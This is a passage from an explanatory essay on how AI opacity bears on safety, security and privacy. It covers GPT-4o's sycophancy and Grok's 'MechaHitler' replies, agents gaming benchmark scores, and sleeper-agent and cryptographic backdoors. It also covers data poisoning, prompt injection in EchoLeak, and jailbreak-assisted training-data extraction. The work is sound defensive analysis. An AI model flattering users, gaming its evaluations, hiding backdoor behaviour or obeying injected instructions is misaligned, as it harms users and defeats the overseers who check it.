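A company would also need to make many edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied up to 1,000 edits in sequence and judged the results under realistic conditions. All but one of the methods averaged 9.3% reliability, while the exception, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%. Earlier work, summarised in *KLOD* (2026), found that models forget previous edits as new ones accumulate and can lose some of their ability to reason and answer questions.

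Some of the damage from editing a model does not appear in the usual checks. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using a cautious form of fine-tuning. The model scored 62.75% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, both before and after the edits. But it became worse at deciding whether to rely on its memory or on a document it was given, even for unedited facts. On a test of answering with retrieved documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Random weight changes of the same overall size barely harmed this ability. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing while the usual editing checks still looked fine.

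Anand's paper is a single-author preprint, and its retrieval test was deliberately harsh, since every question came with an outdated document and a misleading one as well as the correct one. The cautious edits also tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, so a developer who tracked perplexity would have had some warning. Still, the side effect seen in the retrieval test would matter a great deal to a company whose chatbot answers from retrieved documents, and the company could not detect it from an MMLU score.

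Later training can undo a repair. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited models, fine-tuned them on other material, and retested the edits, across 254 configurations. On one of their two sets of facts, full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate by 38% on average, and two methods that need less computation lowered it by just under 30%. In one case the rate fell from 93% to 50%. Occasionally it rose, because edits that had failed began to work after training on unrelated data. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) removed everything related to the edited facts from the later training data, and some edits were still vulnerable. A company that updates its model every few weeks would therefore have to retest every past repair after each update, and it could not assume that an update had removed a malicious edit.

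These experiments concern single facts, mostly in models with eight billion weights or fewer. A fact with a clear subject and a one-word answer is probably the easiest thing to correct in a model. A tendency to flatter users has no obvious key to look up, and unlearning, which means removing a person's data entirely, raises separate problems.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI usually changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, by training it further. In this training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of this kind that agreed with users far too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

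OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a new version of its model before release. Its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

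By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It did not yet know exactly what had gone wrong. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May gave what OpenAI called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

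The rollback shows that a company can stop a fault without finding its cause. It worked because the fault had arrived with the update and OpenAI still had a version without it. Users also lost whatever the update had improved. If a chatbot memorised customers' records during its original training, every later version may contain them, and the company has no version without them to restore.

Opacity helped to hide the new model's flattery, but the more immediate reasons for its launch were a gap in OpenAI's tests and a poor decision. A readable account of the model might have revealed the flattery before release, but a test for sycophancy could have too, and some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed that something was wrong. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' delay in correcting the model exposed many of them to the flattery.

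### Grok's extra instructions

Two months later, on 8 July 2025, another chatbot, Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model late on 7 July had added outdated instructions to the text Grok received. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off on X.

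According to xAI's full statement, reproduced on the Dutch-language page *groks instructies*, the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This made the repair simple, because xAI could identify the added text at fault and delete it. It then replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the problem to confirm that the behaviour had stopped. OpenAI, by contrast, could only name some changes that might have combined to cause its problem.

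Even so, xAI's engineers could not diagnose the fault by reading the added text, which consisted of eleven instructions in plain English. They had to remove parts of it experimentally to find which instructions mattered, and they blamed three. One, the obvious candidate, told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Both might pass for harmless style advice, but by xAI's account they led Grok to echo hate speech already in a thread.

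This also makes it too strong to claim that the model had nothing to do with it. Another model might have responded better to the same instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a fact-check published before xAI's explanation, judged that Grok's training had probably played a part. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have only xAI's word for what its experiments found. The following week, xAI reported that when users asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model had searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme (Willison, 2025). xAI dealt with that, too, by changing the prompts.

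### When nobody can step in

A very large audience read the mistaken text that ChatGPT and Grok produced, and the companies acted within days. Wood and Rebera argue that autonomy makes opacity more dangerous because it removes this chance for people to notice a mistake and respond. In their example, a weapon mistakes an unarmed person for a threat and attacks before anyone has reviewed the video.

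An operator would normally compensate for a system's autonomy by restricting it to situations in which it works well. To do that, she needs to know what causes its errors, and with an opaque system she may not. Opacity and autonomy therefore compound each other's risks. If she sets the wrong limits because the system is opaque, its autonomy prevents her from correcting the resulting mistake, particularly if it is out of communication range.

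How much danger autonomy adds depends on how effective the human check was. Removing a supervisor who approves everything makes little difference. Wood and Rebera themselves point out that people may trust a machine too readily to overrule it, and that nobody can react fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. Part of the danger in trading is unrelated to opacity, because even a program with a readable bug can lose a fortune before anyone reacts. Opacity makes it harder to choose limits in advance, although some limits, such as restricted permissions, do not require anyone to predict the error.

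### Repair by trial and error

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that opaque models are manageable, although the study made almost no attempt to understand the models. It used AI agents to search for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, revealing personal information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

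Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the faulty model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again. The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the method closed. For example, improving from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap to a perfect 1.

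The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they had to improve on every benchmark to succeed. The researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the misbehaviour. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

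In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent raised the model's score on the simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

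Very little of this required knowing how the models worked. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Jailbreaks were a partial exception, because there the agents combined ordinary training with changes to the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations that interpretability researchers had linked to whether it refuses a request. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, the agent could change only the training data.

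These results are strong evidence that engineers can correct a fault without first locating it. If a failure is easy to measure and each attempt takes half an hour, agents can try many changes and keep the one that works. But the method works only if someone has noticed the failure and built good tests for it. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks in April 2025, so agents of this kind would have had no test score to improve.

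The repairs were also incomplete. When Chen and colleagues compared versions of their set-up on sycophancy, the full version closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. An improvement of that size is worthwhile for making a chatbot less flattering, but it would hardly be enough for a model that leaks customers' addresses. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive later training, and Cheng's results on edited facts are a reason to doubt it. Their checks for side effects were also narrow. One of them was MMLU, which can miss damage, since Anand's damaged model scored exactly as before on it.

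Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score, and excluded those results. They could detect the cheating because they knew what a fair attempt looked like. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when people cannot easily judge the quality of research, automated researchers may produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with errors that neither humans nor other agents detect. The developers would then release a faulty model, believing they had repaired it.

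## How can opacity lead to security failures?

GPT-4o's flattery of its users and Grok's praise of Hitler were unintended faults that the public noticed within days. An attacker introduces a fault deliberately and tries to conceal it. She might plant a backdoor in a model's weights, hide instructions in a document that the model will read, or put ordinary malicious code in the file used to distribute the model. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, treats these as separate attacks because they rely on different techniques. Opacity explains much of the danger of backdoors, rather less of the danger of hidden instructions, and none of the danger of malicious files.

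### Undetectable backdoors

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets anyone guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their application, such as adding a few cents to the requested amount. The company sells this trick to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which uses a similar example, proves that under standard cryptographic assumptions the bank may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

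In their definition, the attacker trains a classifier h̃, which outputs +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and keeps a secret key. With the key, she can change any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a practical amount of time can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. One of their results concerns a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions, and the other a bank that can also read every weight.

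An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor from black-box testing. Someone who holds a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker takes a finished model and adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The signature is invalid for practically every input, and the original model then determines the output. If the signature is valid, the added component determines it instead. To find even one input on which the two versions disagree, a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature. This method works for any model and any training procedure. It assumes only that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions, and most of modern cryptography relies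 on the same assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component from someone who can see the weights, but the network's opacity hides it anyway. An analyst who could read the network would recognise a signature checker, which a loan model does not need. She still could not produce a trigger, because the network contains only the public key, but the bank would know enough to reject the model.

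Their white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. One version concerns a simple network with a single hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, and each bᵢ is a single random number. Training adjusts only the wᵢ. The attacker uses the prescribed training algorithm and the bank's data, and tampers only with the random numbers. She picks a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an application then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the decision.

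The gᵢ look like honestly generated random numbers to anyone without k. A program that could efficiently tell the difference could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers think these problems are hard enough to be the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another one-layer network, whose security depends instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

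The attacker deliberately creates this kind of opacity, so it is not a gap in current knowledge that interpretability research might fill. The bank could have the weights, the training data and the best analysts and still not learn that anything was wrong. If the cryptographic assumption holds, nobody without the key can find the backdoor by analyzing the weights in any practical amount of time.

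However, no one builds chatbots this way. A language model's training adjusts all of its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. They do show that a signature backdoor can survive further training, because an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training algorithm no longer changes it. The white-box backdoor also has a practical weakness, since anyone who sees an application before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

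The bank also has defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. This makes sense if the bank is paying for computing power, but not if it needs the company's expertise. The bank could also add random noise to each application several times and average the decisions, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

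### Poisoned training data

The company in the bank example controls the whole training process, but many attackers can only publish text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text such an attacker would need. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

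Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison because they train on so much more. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

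This result undermines the idea that enough clean data will make a small amount of poisoned data harmless, but it doesn't establish what it would take to corrupt a leading commercial model. Those models are probably much larger than any in the study, and gibberish is easy to teach and of little use to most attackers. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted to switch a model from English to German.

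Attackers can poison a model because developers train on more text than they can check, not because the model is opaque. But opacity hides the resulting backdoor in the weights, as it hides any other backdoor.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had already shown in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour can survive several kinds of safety training. They trained language models to behave well in most conversations and badly when a trigger appeared. The trigger could be as innocuous as the current year in the system prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). One of the methods that failed to remove the behaviour was adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. In some cases this taught the models to recognise their real triggers more precisely, so they behaved well on inputs that only resembled the triggers and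 became harder to catch.

That last result is a rare example of opacity causing a repair to make a fault worse. If engineers could have read the trigger from the weights, they would have trained against the trigger itself. The study provides little evidence of how often models acquire such backdoors, because the researchers planted them.

### What a defender can work out from examples

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who contributes a little bad data cannot hide a backdoor as securely as a bank encrypts its customers' passwords if her only influence is through the labels in that data, contrary to what the results above might suggest when combined. Those labels show the model which inputs should set off the bad behaviour.

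Let V be the secret rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and S the attacker's labelled examples of inputs that do and do not satisfy it. Training on S gives a model, Train(S). To see whether an input x activates the backdoor, one runs the model and checks, which Kaneko writes as

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

If the attack succeeded, h agrees with V on nearly all inputs, so the training process has learned V from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn V too. The attacker therefore could not have installed a rule that was too hard for such a defender to learn.

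Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. In one experiment, a sequence of numbers was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from harmless sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. A second rule mixed all the numbers together with secret multipliers, as some encryption schemes do. The attacker's and defender's models both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The defender was also at almost no disadvantage against three backdoor attacks from earlier research that were designed to evade detectors.

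The proof is consistent with the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the attacker either controls the random numbers or writes the backdoor into the model directly. It suggests that a dishonest supplier is a greater threat to a company than a stranger who plants text on the web.

But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a company that has them has usually already seen the backdoor operate. Kaneko also tested a defender who started with only the model and used an existing search method to find likely triggers. This worked well when up to eight secret strings had to appear together. With nine, some runs failed, and with ten, most did.

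### Probes and scanners

In February 2026 Microsoft published research on a scanner that needs no examples of the trigger or knowledge of what the backdoor does. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a suitable prompt can often make them repeat fragments, including the trigger. When a trigger is present, the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text influences the answer, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest. The model's output also becomes much less varied, and part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner collects memorised text, scores suspicious fragments by these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

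*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made models write varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

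Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass more than one time in twenty. Even a much lower rate could be a nuisance when scanning a public collection of models. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would catch about 88 of the 100 backdoored models but also flag 999 clean ones, so more than nine alarms in ten would be false.

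The scanner's main premise also fails for some backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A distinctive phrase may leak this way, but a general writing style apparently leaks much less. Microsoft says its scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends it as one defence among several.

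Other detectors examine a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights by comparing them with the changes in clean models. In one test, the original method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them in smaller steps than the models used to set the threshold. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models. However, the threshold for one family of models was based on a single clean example.

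The false alarms illustrate a concern raised by Yan, Mo and colleagues in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, that detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not do as well on backdoors planted by real attackers. Those attackers have no reason to train a model the way a benchmark's designers did.

A backdoor is easier to notice when it activates. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though researchers had built them from generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not reveal the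 trigger. An operator could run such a probe on every conversation, but even a small error rate would produce many errors over millions of conversations. The sleeper agents were also created artificially and tested under controlled conditions.

Detecting a trigger does not necessarily reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some of the features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. As with the edited facts in GPT-J, the place where information shows up in a model may be the wrong place to intervene.

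*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment. It covers a research programme that a US intelligence agency launched in 2019. Detectors that analysed weights were fast but became much less effective on large models. Methods that worked backwards to the trigger did better but needed far more computation. Neither approach transferred easily from images to text. The report calls large language models an unsolved security problem for which the traditional detection methods are obsolete. The programme also found no way to remove a backdoor and be certain that nothing remained.

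Reese and colleagues also found that models pick up "natural" Trojans without any attacker. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit this just like a planted trigger. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* similarly notes that the prompt "Respond Spanish:" triggers a change in a language model's behaviour, but nobody objects to it. The post concludes that a defender who does not know what the attacker wants cannot find a good backdoor and will raise many false alarms. Microsoft's results suggest that this is too strong, at least for triggers that produce a fixed and suspicious output, but it remains a fair objection to the hope of detecting every backdoor with one tool.

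These tools reduce how much a model's opacity helps an attacker hide, and most of them, like the forecasts of emergent misalignment, do so without explaining the model. But they need white-box access, so a company that rents a model has to rely on the provider to run them.

### Why language models obey the wrong text

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights or training data can still try to control it through its input. Suppose a company's support chatbot can look up orders and send emails. A stranger sends the company a message that includes an instruction for the chatbot to forward another customer's details. If the chatbot complies, this is a successful prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it should treat only as information.

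The UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Many websites used to insert whatever a visitor typed directly into a database command, so a visitor could type something that the database would execute. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

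A language model has no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents reach it as one sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text. Developers can put markers around the documents and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but the markers are part of the same input, and nothing in the network's arithmetic prevents the marked text from acting as an instruction. The Centre warns that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can its database counterpart. It advises them to design systems that limit the damage a model can do if it follows injected instructions.

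The danger depends heavily on what the model can do. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* how an AI agent acts on its user's behalf. A program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for sending invitations. The model replies with the name of a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished, often without the user seeing the steps. Anything a tool returns, including an email from a stranger, can influence which tool the model calls next.

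Rescorla considers an agent's behaviour untrustworthy once the agent has read input from a third party. He reports that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to restrict what it can do. The same precaution makes sense without an attacker, since agents can also exceed their limits unprompted, as in the intrusions of 2026.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that showed how prompt injection can expose private data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and their company's documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not have to open it or click on anything.

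The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. Later, when the employee asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could retrieve the email along with confidential files. The model then had the attacker's instructions and the company's secrets in the same sequence of text. Following the instructions, it wrote an answer that included a web address containing some of the confidential information. The employee's software automatically contacted that address to load an image, which sent the information outside the company.

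Several safeguards should have prevented this. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the email's wording got past it. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The software also restricted where images could come from, but the researchers found a route through a Microsoft service it trusted. Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no customers who had been attacked.

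Only the failure of the filter had much to do with opacity. Microsoft could test the filter on examples but could not prove that it would recognise every instruction Copilot might obey. The missed links and the trusted route were gaps in ordinary rules, the kind engineers can find by reading the software. The design mattered more than any single gap because it allowed one system to read a stranger's email, search confidential files and trigger an outside request. Microsoft could have stopped the leak by preventing any one of these, without making the model less opaque.

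### Would an interpretable model be safe from prompt injection?

Opacity makes prompt injection harder to defend against, and it hides which wordings will succeed. If a model were perfectly interpretable, engineers could watch which parts of the text it was treating as instructions as it worked, and stop it when one of them came from an email. They would not have to guess how an attacker might phrase an instruction, because they could detect the model's response to it. Amodei hopes for something similar with jailbreaks.

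Opacity does not cause the underlying weakness, though. Websites vulnerable to database attacks ran on readable code, and programmers knew exactly why the attacks worked. That understanding helped because it showed them how to separate commands from data. A readable language model would still receive both in one sequence, so it could still follow instructions in a stranger's email, even if engineers fully understood why.

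Defining what the engineers should block might be even harder. If an employee tells Copilot to do whatever a colleague requests in an email, Copilot should follow the instructions in that email. The same instructions from an outsider may be an attack. The difference depends on who sent the email and what the employee wanted, and engineers can't find either in the model's weights. Interpretability could show them what the model is doing, but they would still need rules about whose instructions the model should follow.

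### Malicious code in shared model files

Someone who downloads a language model gets both its weights and the code that turns them into answers. Microsoft points out in its account of the scanner that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code can run as soon as someone loads the model, before it answers any questions.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) examines how widely used machine-learning frameworks save and load models. Several rely on pickle, a standard Python format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding an object, which the computer carries out when it opens the file. If an attacker wrote those instructions, opening the file runs her program, which can steal files or take control of the machine. This attack does not involve the model's weights.

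Safer formats are usually more limited. One option is to save only the weights as plain numbers, so the user has to get the code that defines the model elsewhere and trust that source too. Another, ONNX, describes the whole model but allows only a fixed list of mathematical operations, so it cannot represent every model. Other formats try to store a complete model safely. For example, Keras, a popular framework, has a "safe mode" that blocks certain kinds of embedded code.

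Digregorio and colleagues examined systems that make such promises and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that each let an attacker run arbitrary code, including the first officially recorded flaws in Keras's safe mode. The affected files were supposed to be safe because they described the model as data, but a loader that builds a complete model from a description has to select which code to call, and a malicious description can exploit that selection.

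Model-sharing websites provide uneven protection. Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2.1 million models at the time of the study, scans uploads for malware and checks pickle files for suspicious components. Kaggle does not publicly document any such scanning and relies mainly on running models in an isolated environment. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners and found that security-related names and claims in the documentation made them feel safer than the evidence warranted. A label such as "safe mode" can thus increase the danger if it leads people to open files they would otherwise have avoided.

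A malicious pickle file is dangerous whether or not anyone can understand the model it contains. A small decision tree that a loan officer could follow by hand is as dangerous as a large neural network if it comes in such a file. The remedies come from conventional computer security, such as restricting what a file can contain and loading unfamiliar models on an isolated machine that holds no sensitive data.

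## How can opacity lead to privacy harm?

A record that a model has memorised can harm someone who has never used the model, unlike a malicious model file, which harms the person who opens it. If a developer trains a chatbot on old support tickets, a customer's address may end up in the weights without her knowledge. The developer may not know either, because nobody can search the weights as they would search a database.

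### What it means to memorise a record

A model has memorised a piece of training text if it gives that text an unusually high probability because it trained on it. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it writes a whole continuation y₁ … yₗ after a prompt is a product:

P(y₁ … yₗ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₗ | prompt, y₁ … yₗ₋₁).

If an address is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the model will write the whole address in about 35% of attempts. At 0.5 per token, it will do so in about one attempt in a thousand.

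A model can assign a high probability to text it has not memorised, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared training text with similar text that the model could not have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. When the next ten tokens had to match exactly, the model succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages. The unseen passages gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When 50 tokens had to match, the success rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was at most 0.04%, so nearly all the matches reflected memorisation. This complicates privacy research, because an email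 address or phone number is usually much closer to ten tokens than to 50.

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce what it has memorised, and a model can memorise far more than anyone can extract. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, another open model, assigned to each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorised if it was more probable than every passage in a newer book by the same author, after removing the newer book's quotations of older text. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But some of those passages had a probability of only about 10⁻²¹. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage. Within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word.

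A developer that still has its old tickets could use the same calculation to check for the customer's address, by computing how likely the model is to write her address after her name and comparing the result with those for similar customers whose tickets it had never used. This needs white-box access but no interpretability, so a developer can detect some memorised records even in an opaque model. However, the developer has to know which record to look for and which prompts to try. Cooper and colleagues stress that a low probability for one way of prompting is not evidence that the record is absent.

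### Extraction from commercial models

Companies that sell access to chatbots train them to behave like assistants and often to refuse requests for training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first ran a known extraction attack on nine open models. Between 0.1% and 1.5% of the models' output consisted of 50-token sequences from training data. The same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT, extracted almost no training data. The company's training seemed to work very well, since the model appeared to be 50 times more private than any earlier one.

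The researchers then found a prompt that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce ordinary web text, and it emitted training data 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered over 10,000 training examples, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of public web data for exact matches. They estimated that further queries would yield more than ten times as many. The assistant training had changed what the model usually said without removing what it had memorised, and nobody could have learned this from its usual answers.

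That attack worked only on one model, and OpenAI had 90 days to respond before the researchers published it. Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

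| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation queries | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

As a control, the researchers tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue even its opening. The results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and reported the run that recovered the most text. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the study shows that large amounts of memorised text could still be extracted from commercial models in 2025 despite their safeguards.

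### How much personal data do models leak?

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and a famous novel appears on the web in many copies, while a customer's address may appear only once. The book results therefore show that extraction is possible, but not how often it would recover a customer's address.

According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), the web text in training sets contains millions of instances of personal data, and many datasets have no documentation of where it is. Researchers who try to extract this data consider attackers with different amounts of knowledge. For example, *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who has some of the training text from one who has little more than the victim's name. It used 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses from one training set.

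An attacker may be able to extract email addresses from a model without knowing even a name. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent the open model GPT-J only a blank email header, 5,000 times. On average over three runs, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the energy company Enron's emails, which were in its training data. Company addresses follow a pattern, so a few of the 374 may have been lucky guesses.

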